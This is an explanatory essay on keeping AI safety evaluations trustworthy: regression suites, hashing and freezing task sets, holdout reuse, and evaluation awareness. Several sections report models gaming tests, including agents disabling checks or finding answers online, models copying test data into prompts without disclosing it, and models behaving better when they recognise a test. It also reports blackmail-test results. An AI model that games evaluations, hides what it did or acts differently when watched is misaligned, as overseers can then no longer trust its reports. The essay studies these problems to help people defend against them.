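The bug came from a change meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working but lost more and more of the reasoning behind its choices. The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

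Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew which code to examine by then, so the result shows that a review could have caught the bug, but not that it would have at the time.

The prompt included an instruction to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider range of evaluations to find out whether any part of it was causing harm. This is a paired comparison, because the prompts being compared differ by only one line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

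Its account leaves out how many evaluations or runs this took. If a team tests many lines on many evaluations, some will show a 3% drop by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop. A real drop of that size is also hard to detect. If an agent passes about 80% of the time, a team could need up to 2,900 runs of each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points.

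### Did the evaluations fail, or cover too little?

A sceptic of regression suites could reasonably point out that Anthropic, despite its resources, learned of the decline in Claude Code's quality from its customers. It began investigating in early March, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that internal testing missed all three changes, partly because the evaluations were too narrow.

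When Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort, its evaluations showed slightly lower scores, which it accepted in exchange for shorter delays. It later called this the wrong tradeoff. More tests might have shown how much the change mattered to users, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how large a loss to accept.

The prompt change fits the narrow-coverage explanation best, since a broader set of evaluations found the problem that the original set had missed. The bug fits it less well, because a suite that starts every task in a new session would never trigger a fault that appears only after an hour of inactivity, however many tasks it contains. A task that imitated such a session could have exposed the fault, but only if someone had thought to write it.

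Together, the three changes are evidence that this suite covered too little, not that regression testing doesn't work. But no suite can cover every situation in which an agent might get worse, and Anthropic's response partly reflects this. It promised to run a broad suite for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact version customers receive, and that it would gradually release any change that might reduce quality, after a trial period. Everyday use and gradual release can expose faults that nobody has written a test for.

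Once a team knows about such a fault, it can add a test for it. Anthropic's guide recommends turning every incident into a permanent task. For the Claude Code bug, the task would have to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity and check whether the agent still has its earlier reasoning several turns later.

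## What do freezing and hashing a task set prove?

Outsiders could see that BridgeMind had changed its hallucination test between two runs, but they could not tell if a team with secret tasks had reworded one prompt or loosened one grader. A team that freezes its task set promises not to make such changes. Hashing the set lets other people check later whether the team kept that promise, without seeing the tasks in advance.

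### From files to a published hash

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct an unpredictable file from its hash.

For the six-task suite, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The team freezes the tasks, graders and settings.
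2. It writes a manifest, which lists every file and setting that can affect a result, with a hash or version for each.
3. It adds a long random number, known as a salt, to the manifest and hashes the two together.
4. It publishes this combined hash through a service that records the date independently, such as a public archive.
5. It runs the models.
6. It gives the files, manifest and salt to the public or to an auditor, who recomputes the hashes and compares the result with the published one.

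One short string can cover the whole suite because hashes can themselves be hashed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses this method to protect records of how a company trained a model. It splits each record into chunks, hashes the chunks, joins those hashes end to end (the ‖ sign) and hashes the result:

H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

The final hash depends on every chunk and on their order. In a task suite, each file takes the place of a chunk.

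Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it later to show different contents.

The independent date matters because a team could otherwise produce the hash after seeing the results and backdate it. But a timestamp shows only that the files existed by a certain date, and the team may have run the models before then. A team could try 20 traps, keep the five that its agent passed, publish their hash and run the agent again. Outsiders testing a model released after the timestamp could not have done this unless they had early access, but the company that built the model might have been testing it for months.

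### Why a short answer needs a salt

Suppose the answer file in one of the traps contains a four-digit number, and the team publishes the file's hash. Anyone can hash all 10,000 possible numbers in well under a second and see which one matches.

A salt prevents this. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a protocol for checking how an outside company fine-tuned a model, commits to each record B by computing

c = BLAKE3(B ‖ ω)

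where BLAKE3 is another hash function and ω is a random salt of 256 bits. Someone who guesses the record correctly still cannot confirm the guess without the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The team has to keep the salt secret until the reveal, and must not lose it, because without it nobody can check the files against the commitment.

One salt is enough if the team publishes only the combined hash. If it also publishes the manifest, or wants to reveal one task while keeping the rest secret, each file needs its own salt.

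### Hashmarks

Hashmarking uses hashes for a different purpose, to let anyone test a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject without making the answers public. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer independently and hash their answers too. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or for which their hashes differ, then publishes the rest with the hashed answers. A developer can then hash a model's answers and check whether they match.

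The developer must be able to compute the same hash, so the salt cannot be secret. Hashmarking uses the text of the question as the salt. This stops attackers from using one precomputed table of hashed answers on every question, but they can still guess answers one question at a time.

The main defence against guessing is a deliberately slow hash function. With one suggested setting, each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary computer. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100. Trying both answers to a yes-or-no question would take two minutes on one core. An attacker can also use a language model to rank the possible answers and try the most likely ones first, and slow hashing gives only limited protection against this.

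Hashing the answers suits only questions with one short, exact answer, because a response that differs from the official one by a single character counts as wrong. The published questions may themselves draw attention to a dangerous subject. The hashes also don't stop a model from hiding what it knows or a developer from lying about the score.

Hashmarking would help little with the five traps, because they test how the agent behaves over many steps, such as whether it opens a file. The team has to hide the whole task and keep a record of each run.

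### What belongs in the manifest

*Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (Shen and Zhong, 2026) gives a detailed example of a manifest. Shen and Zhong tested software that works out how to correct errors in a quantum computer. Their manifest lists the path, role, size and SHA-256 hash of every file that affects a verdict. It also records the platform, the versions of the programming language and every library, and the git commit, which identifies a saved state of the code. It notes whether the code had been changed since that commit, because the commit would then not match the code that ran. One combined hash covers the whole set.

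The manifest also contains a rule, set in advance, for deciding which software defects may count in a later part of the study. Shen and Zhong did all this so that others could check the claim that "this analysis was fixed before that data existed".

An AI safety suite needs some further entries, because an agent's behaviour depends on so much besides the prompt:

| Item | What to fix | What could otherwise happen |
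|---|---|---|
| Graders | Scripts, reference answers and pass conditions | A looser condition turns failures into passes |
| Judge model | Exact version, instructions and settings | The provider replaces the model behind a general name |
| Container image (the packaged software environment) | Its digest, a hash of the contents | A label such as "latest" comes to mean different software |
| Tools and harness | Code and version numbers | A new tool opens or closes a shortcut |
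| Sampling and limits | Temperature, token and time limits, number of runs | The agent runs out of time before it reaches the trap |
| Excluded runs | The conditions for discarding a run | The team discards failures after seeing them |
| Scoring | The formula and the alarm threshold | The team chooses the formula that gives the better result |

The manifest leaves out the model or agent under test because that is what changes between versions. The team records the identifier of the model or agent with each run instead. The team cannot hash a model that runs on another company's servers, so it has to use the most specific identifier available and trust the provider not to change the model behind it. The same is true of a judge model hosted this way, and if the provider withdraws the judge, the team can no longer repeat the grading exactly.

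Excluding runs after the test can cancel an alarm. Under the rule from the previous section, four failures in 50 runs raise an alarm. If the agent fails five runs and the team then decides that two of them had technical faults, only three failures remain and there is no alarm. The team may be right about the faults, but it should have decided beforehand what counts as one.

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how much written instructions help scientific agents. It attaches hashes of the task inputs, tool versions, data sources and grader rules to every result. If an agent tries to reach a blocked website, the benchmark flags and reports the run but doesn't count its result. That rule makes sense when the aim is to measure scientific work. In a safety suite, however, the attempt may be the behaviour the team is looking for, and excluding the run would remove the failure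 from the score.

Changing the scoring formula can change which system ranks first, even when the results stay the same. Two published runs of TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, cover the same 34 tasks. With partial credit, the run with Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 36% and the one with Claude Sonnet 4 scores 22%. If only fully completed tasks count, the order reverses, with scores of 12% and 15%.

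### What published evaluations leave out

That example comes from *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026), which examines how much of this information published evaluations preserve. Qin and Tong took a snapshot of Inspect Evals, a large community collection of tests that run on software from AISI and Meridian Labs. For each of 124 evaluations, they tried to reconstruct a published claim from the available evidence, and they succeeded with 14.

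Before they began, they had excluded four other evaluations because each required at least one file or image that was not pinned to a fixed version. SWE-Lancer used container images under a label that its maintainers could move to new contents. A set of hacking challenges from Google DeepMind downloaded images without specifying their digests. OSWorld fixed the version of its main code but downloaded fonts from a branch that could change at any time. The fonts matter because OSWorld tests agents that read a computer screen.

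The remaining 124 evaluations had already passed this check, so unpinned files cannot explain most of the 110 failures. Qin and Tong recorded the first missing item for 103 of them. In 47, they could not tie the source or the recorded outputs to the published claim. Another 35 had no outputs from different systems on the same tasks. In nine, a judge model's responses and decisions were incomplete. The other 12 had various problems, such as no stated rule for missing results.

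A team that hashes only its tasks could end up in the same position, with no way for anyone to check a past result. Anyone could rerun the test, but that would not show what happened in the earlier run. The team should therefore save the transcripts, final files and judge decisions from every run, and hash them as soon as the run ends.

Qin and Tong looked only at public material linked to one version of one collection, and they do not present their figures as an estimate for AI evaluations in general. A failure also doesn't mean the benchmark is faulty, because the missing records may exist in private.

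### Fixing a mistake after the freeze

Frozen sets contain mistakes, like any other software. Suppose the grader for the editable-tests trap compares files' last-saved dates. It would fail an agent whose tools re-save every file without changing it. The team could quietly fix the grader, but then the set would no longer match the published hash. Otherwise, the grader will keep recording false failures.

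When a team finds an error in a frozen task set, it usually publishes a second version that names the first. The new manifest includes the old manifest's hash, so if the team later alters the first version, the hash will no longer match. A note explains what was wrong, what changed and which results are affected. The team can regrade earlier runs if only the grader changed and it kept the final files, but if the task itself changed, it has to run the old agent again.

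Shen and Zhong did something similar. They planted faults in the software's output and predicted that one checking method would catch all 219 faults of a certain type. It caught 215. They found that they had given the method only one presentation of each problem, when it was supposed to examine several. They repaired the test as their plan required and ran it again, and the method caught all 219. The paper reports both figures, and a separate file records each correction they made during the work.

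A repair that brings a result into line with a prediction deserves some suspicion, because people look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. Here the repair also favoured a rival method over Shen and Zhong's own, which caught 215. Readers can judge such a repair only if they have both results and the reason for the change.

Sometimes the frozen rule is unsuitable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when small models would acquire an ability during training. He had defined acquisition in advance as the point where a model reached half its own maximum score. In one public set of models, an unusually high score late in training made this definition useless. He replaced it with a fixed threshold and explained the change in the paper.

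### What a matching hash does not prove

If the revealed files match the hash, they are the files the team committed to. If the timestamp is also sound, the files existed by that date. This leaves open several other things a reader might want to know.

The hash hides the tasks only from people who have no other access to them. The company's own developers may have read the tasks, tuned the agent to them or included them in training data, and the hash would be the same.

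Freezing and hashing a task set does not show that the tasks are good. A faulty grader can match its hash just as a correct one can, and so can five nearly identical trap tasks. Shen and Zhong acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. They published 639 pieces of evidence that certain answers were not the best available, along with a program that lets anyone check them. All 639 passed, but that does not show whether they chose the test cases well.

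The hash of a task file also cannot show that a run took place as described. *ReplayAudit* makes the same point about training records and has an auditor repeat some of the steps. Repeating an agent's run is harder because the agent may behave differently the second time.

The hardest gap to close is that a team can hash several sets and never reveal some of them. Suppose an agent cheats on 20% of tasks, and the team draws ten sets of five traps and publishes a hash for each. The agent has a 33% chance of passing any one set (0.8⁵) and a 98% chance of passing at least one of the ten. The team could then reveal only a set that the agent passed. The hash would match and the date would be genuine, but the clean record would be very little evidence that the agent doesn't cheat.

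To prevent this, someone has to count every set, including those the team abandons. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for testing AI research agents, requires a team to register its models, tools, budgets, selection rules and analysis before the run. Each audit the team starts uses part of a fixed error budget, even if the team never finishes it. If ten sets shared a 5% error budget equally, each would get 0.5%. Five clean passes on one of those sets would then give an upper bound of 65% on the failure rate, compared with 45% if that set had the whole budget.

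*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) proposes similar rules for disputes over who owns a model. Each claimant commits to its test before release and may not change it afterwards. An auditor then runs every registered test with its original threshold, including those that fail. Without a valid earlier commitment, the result is inconclusive. For safety suites, these rules would still depend on an honest and complete register, because a team could commit to extra sets under another name.

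### Who should hold the tasks?

In the simplest arrangement, a team publishes its own commitments. Howe did this with a public chain of git commits. He says he recorded every prediction, frozen rule and verdict before the relevant data existed, and he reports four cases in which the results met conditions he had set for abandoning an idea. Publishing these failures makes his account more credible. But the date on a git commit comes from the author's own computer, and an author can rewrite the history before uploading it. A hosting service or archive can confirm when it received the files, but its records can't show whether the author had already run the experiment in private.

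With third-party custody, an outside body keeps the tasks and runs the tests. NIST launched a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a private dataset and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests without showing their developers the data. Participation is voluntary, and NIST protects both data and models under the US government's rules for sensitive but unclassified information.

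This arrangement provides better evidence of secrecy than a hash can. It also makes a bad result harder to hide. NIST's *AITE Overview* says results for all submitted systems appear on the website with the names of the organisations that submitted them. But a company can still test its model privately first and decide not to take part.

AITE's first three tasks involve interpreting images of quantum devices (641 trials), genetic data (10,000) and public emergencies (3,000), so it is not yet a safety test for agents. Keeping a test set in custody also does not make it more representative. Despite the large number of trials, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme has only a few of each.

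An outside custodian can also make mistakes or change a file, so it is worth hashing the set even when the developer never holds it. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Question | Team publishes its own hash | Team also opens the files to an auditor | Third party holds and runs the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the committed files? | Yes, once the team reveals them | Yes, and the public need not see them | Only if the third party also publishes a hash |
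| Did developers see the tasks? | Unknown | Usually yes, if the team wrote them | No, if the third party kept them secret |
| Do the graders work? | Unknown until the reveal | The auditor can check | The third party can check |
| Did anyone drop a bad result? | Unknown | The auditor can check, given a full register | Much harder for tests the third party ran |

An auditor can inspect a random sample of tasks instead of opening every one, provided the team has committed to the full set and cannot influence which tasks are chosen. If the team generated the random numbers itself, it could keep drawing until it got a convenient sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to choose the sample using a public random number generated after the data is fixed. NIST's randomness beacon publishes such numbers.

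If k of N tasks are faulty and the auditor opens s of them at random, the probability of finding at least one faulty task is

1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s tasks from N. With 31 faulty tasks in a suite of 311, opening 20 would reveal at least one about 89% of the time. With one faulty task in a suite of six, opening two would reveal it only a third of the time. A team with six tasks would do better to let the auditor inspect all of them under a confidentiality agreement.

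## How does a held-out set lose its value with use?

A task set can match its published hash and still become less informative over time. Developers may pick whichever version of an agent happened to score well, or correct its behaviour on a failed task but nowhere else. The tasks may leak into training data or prompts. A newer agent may also recognise them as tests and behave well only on them.

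### Picking the best of ten versions

Suppose a team saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, and each one cheats in 20% of its runs on every trap. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record, as with the ten hashed task sets in the previous section. If the team releases that checkpoint because of its clean record, the released model will cheat as often as the other nine would. Even if every checkpoint cheated half the time, the chance of at least one clean record would be 27%.

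The team can detect this kind of luck by running the chosen checkpoint again and counting only the new runs. But a checkpoint may also win because it behaves well on these five traps while being no better on others, and the team would need new traps to find that out.

If the team fixes its list of ten versions before testing, it can correct for the selection by dividing the 5% allowed error rate among the versions, as it would for ten task sets. This correction fails when each version depends on the results of earlier ones, as it usually does during development.

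In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated the problem. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. They labelled each example by a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also did so in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets but no better than chance on fresh data.

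### How much each result gives away

The harm depends on how much developers learn about the held-out set. Suppose the results they have seen amount to k yes-or-no answers. Those answers have at most 2^k possible combinations, and each could lead the developers to build a different next version of the model. If the set has a probability β of misleading them about any one version chosen in advance, the probability that it misleads them about the version they actually build is at most 2^k × β.

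With five traps, the guarantee disappears after very few reports. A report that lists the result for each trap contains five yes-or-no answers, so with β at 5% the limit after one report is 32 × 5%, or 160%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. If the team reports only whether the agent passed all five, the limit reaches 160% after five reports. These limits describe the worst case, and ordinary developers do not exploit all the information in the reports, but the team has no proof that it is safe.

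Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout to make a large holdout set last longer. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program does the following:

1. It computes the classifier's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
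3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single example has much effect on the answers. In the coin-flip simulation, this prevented the false 63%. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of times the analyst may overfit grows only with the square of that size, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes. The formulas also contain large constants, so a set of six tasks doesn't allow 36 such mistakes.

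A related method, SparseValidate, has a simpler formula. It answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set and limits the number of failed checks to

B ≤ τ²n / ln m

where n is the number of examples, m is the number of questions and τ is the error the analyst will tolerate. With six tasks and ten questions, B is below 1 unless the team accepts an error of 62 percentage points. Allowing one failed check with an error of 10 points would take about 230 tasks.

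*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit many times and see their score on a hidden set. An entrant can submit random guesses, keep those that score better than chance and take a majority vote among them. When Blum and Hardt tried this against 4,000 hidden labels, the majority vote scored much better than chance on those labels but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

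The Ladder is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise shows the old score again. With k submissions and n hidden examples, its error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote trick can make the error grow as √(k/n), which is much faster in k.

On six tasks, the Ladder would hide most of what the team wants to know, because the agent would have to gain two tasks at once to change the published score. In the version that calculates its margin from the results, an improvement has to exceed s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences between the old and new versions' scores. If the new version passes one task that the old one failed and loses none, the improvement and s/√n are both exactly 1/6, so the published score stays the same.

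Giving several developers their own Ladder requires a larger test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the error. Ignoring constants, five developers with one account each would need about 5,000 tasks for an error of 10 points. All these methods also assume that the tasks are a random sample, which hand-picked traps are not.

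Reuse sometimes does little harm. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions and a public leaderboard based on 3,600 examples. They suggest that people who use a hidden set only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better are already following the Ladder's rule.

### Repairing the task but not the behaviour

Suppose an agent fails the editable-tests trap, so the team instructs it never to edit anything in the tests folder. The agent now passes, but it may still alter the script that runs the tests or a configuration file that sets which tests count.

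Training can be just as narrow. Anthropic, for example, trained a model on prompts similar to its blackmail test. The company considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios meant to tempt it into misbehaving, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

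Training can also improve a model's behaviour more broadly. Anthropic had more success with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and with stories about AIs that act admirably. This material improved behaviour on the tests even though it looked nothing like them.

A team can judge how broad a repair is only with tasks that played no part in it. If the team repairs the agent's behaviour on two of the five traps and the agent then passes all five, at most three of those passes are held-out evidence. Three passes give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate, and even that is optimistic, because the old version already passed these three traps.

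### Leaks into training data, prompts and the test itself

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, whose code many AI developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models had memorised the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a judge model checked in the strongest cases that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

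Memory is especially useful when a task is faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name missing from the description, so a correct solution would fail unless the model guessed or remembered the name. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned roughly which software release introduced the option the tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its audit does not show how many points memory added to any model's score.

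Secret tasks can leak through the developers' own tools. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher gave four models a spam classifier's prompt and its test messages, and asked for about ten new examples to improve the prompt. Qwen3-coder copied test messages into the prompt in 15 of 20 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 of 20. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied any, although Sonnet's examples closely followed the pattern of the test messages. Gemini's responses disclosed the copying in only two of its 11 cases, and Qwen's never did. When the researcher objected, Qwen copied test messages again in four of its 15 cases. A developer who looked only at the classifier's score would have seen an improvement. A team can prevent this copying by keeping its held-out files out of any workspace that a coding assistant can read.

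An agent can also find answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman searched past test runs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. They distinguish solution contamination, where an agent finds the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a fault in the scoring. Their figures are lower bounds on the share of runs that succeeded through cheating:

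| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Others have found larger effects. According to CAISI's *Background*, when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked its models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

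If a description of a trap reaches the training data, the model may learn what the grader looks for, or just that the situation is a test. This harm differs from that of a leaked answer, because a model doesn't need a secret answer to pass a trap.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

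Part of this may reflect the mix of transcripts. Chats made up a larger share of the tests than of the real transcripts, so a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60. Li and colleagues found other distortions. Models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use, and questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

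Models' internal activations also differ between test prompts and real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the activations of six models could tell the two apart in all six. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

The most important question about a trap is whether a model that recognises it behaves differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.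 As cheema points out, the system card gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some idea of the effect on one trap. peralice began the prompt with the added line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it still exploited a flawed programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, and seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5 did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

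Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings. They compared the results with roughly similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

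The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The comparison with real use was approximate, and six models are too few for a general conclusion.

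A team can add peralice's line to its own traps and compare the pass rates with and without it. If the agent behaves better with the line, its pass rate without the line may depend on how often it recognises the trap on its own. If nothing changes, knowing about the test may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have already recognised the trap.

OpenAI has found that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. A frozen set can therefore lose value even if nobody uses it.

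### What the remedies cost

No single remedy deals with all of these problems:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the set only on versions ready for release | Selection and narrow repairs | The team discovers problems late |
| Report only pass or fail for the whole set | Selection and narrow repairs | Developers don't know what to fix |
| Keep a second, untouched set | Exposing selection and narrow repairs | More tasks to write, and the set is no longer untouched once someone acts on its results |
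| Write fresh variants of old tasks | Memorised answers | Variants may differ in difficulty and keep the original's weaknesses |
| Retire tasks under a fixed rule | Leaked or recognised tasks | The comparison with earlier versions breaks |

Limiting access to the held-out set conflicts with frequent regression testing, so the team can run a separate regression suite every week and save the held-out set for releases. If the agent fails the held-out set, someone outside the development team can read the transcripts and describe the problem in general terms, such as "it used a source it had been told not to open". This description still reveals something about the task, but less than sharing the full task would.

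Blocking an agent's access to answers can also make a test less realistic. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but allows software installation and some approved websites in cyber tests because agents have legitimate uses for them. It also suggests hidden checks, such as testing a program on values the agent has not seen. For public tasks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter documents out of training data. A canary string works only if developers filter for it, and the team should hide it from the agent during the test, since it would reveal that the task is a benchmark.

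The team should set a retirement rule before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to retire whichever tasks its agent fails. A reasonable rule would retire a task from the held-out set once developers have used its transcripts to change the agent, its contents have leaked, or the agent regularly says that the task is a test. A task that developers have only trained against can move to the regression suite.

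Replacement test sets have their own faults. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Even improving a task makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the same agents had lower success rates after the benchmark's developers closed loopholes in its tasks.

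The example team would face the same difficulty. If the old version passed a retired trap in 98% of runs and the new version passes the replacement trap in 80%, the difference could come from the agent or from the task. To find out which, the team has to run the old version on the replacement too, and should do so before retiring the original trap, because the provider may later withdraw the old model. Replacing one trap at a time also helps, since results on the other four remain comparable.

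## Should task versions that failed be kept and reported?

The six tasks in the example suite are probably not the first six the team wrote. A trap usually goes through several drafts, and the team abandons some of them. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell whether the team dropped the others because they were faulty or because it disliked their results.

Psychologists call the behaviour or ability that a test is designed to measure a construct. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect that construct, and many AI tests are weak in this respect. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found problems in the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured, choice of tasks and scoring. A failed construct is a task version that its designers abandoned because it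 did not measure what they intended.

### How a trap can fail

Some drafts leave the agent no legitimate way to succeed. Suppose the inventable-metric trap collects its table through a form that rejects blank cells. Even an honest agent must then either make up the missing figure or leave the job unfinished. The grader fails it in both cases, so the result is better evidence of a flaw in the form than of a flaw in the agent.

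A shortcut that no model notices causes the opposite error. If the answer file is in a folder that agents never look at, they all pass, but the test hasn't shown whether they would use the file if they found it. The grader can also mark honest work as cheating. For example, a grader that searches the agent's output for the stored answer will flag an agent that calculated the same answer itself.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) reports two groups of traps that failed as tests. The benchmark measures how well coding agents use what they learned in earlier sessions on the same project. Four of its traps test whether an agent rejects a false lesson, and two test whether it holds back when the evidence is insufficient. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions passed all 18 runs of these six traps. Singh had set a rule in advance that such an agent should have room to fail, so neither group counted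 as valid evidence of the ability it was designed to test.

### Dropping a draft because of its result

Anyone could find the fault in the form without seeing any results, so the team can drop that draft without biasing its findings, provided it checks every draft in the same way. Dropping a draft because the agent cheated and the team hoped it wouldn't does bias the findings. A researcher who wants to demonstrate cheating can also bias them by discarding each scenario in which the model behaves well.

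Suppose each draft of a task has a 10% chance of producing the finding the researcher wants because of an artefact, such as an instruction the model misreads. If the drafts are independent, the probability that at least one of twelve will do so is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. This probability passes 50% at the seventh draft. A researcher who publishes only the successful draft may honestly believe that the first eleven were poorly designed and the twelfth worked.

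Rerunning the twelfth draft would not expose the problem, because an ambiguous instruction can mislead the model every time. A lucky model checkpoint, by contrast, tends to do worse when retested. The number of drafts is much more informative. Twelve drafts would produce 1.2 false findings on average, so one positive result is about as many as artefacts alone would produce. Four or more positive results would be much stronger evidence, since artefacts alone would produce that many only 2.6% of the time. But drafts of one trap often share the same flaw, so even four may be weaker evidence than this suggests.

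Removing faulty traps can bias the result if the team reviews only the traps the agent failed, even when every removed trap has a real fault. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 traps, and a careful reviewer would find a fault in 30% of the traps, with faults equally common among those the agent passed and those it failed. If the team reviews only the 20 failures, it will remove about six, and the failure rate will fall from 20% to 15% (14 out of 94). If it reviews all 100, it will remove about 30, and the rate will stay at about 20%.

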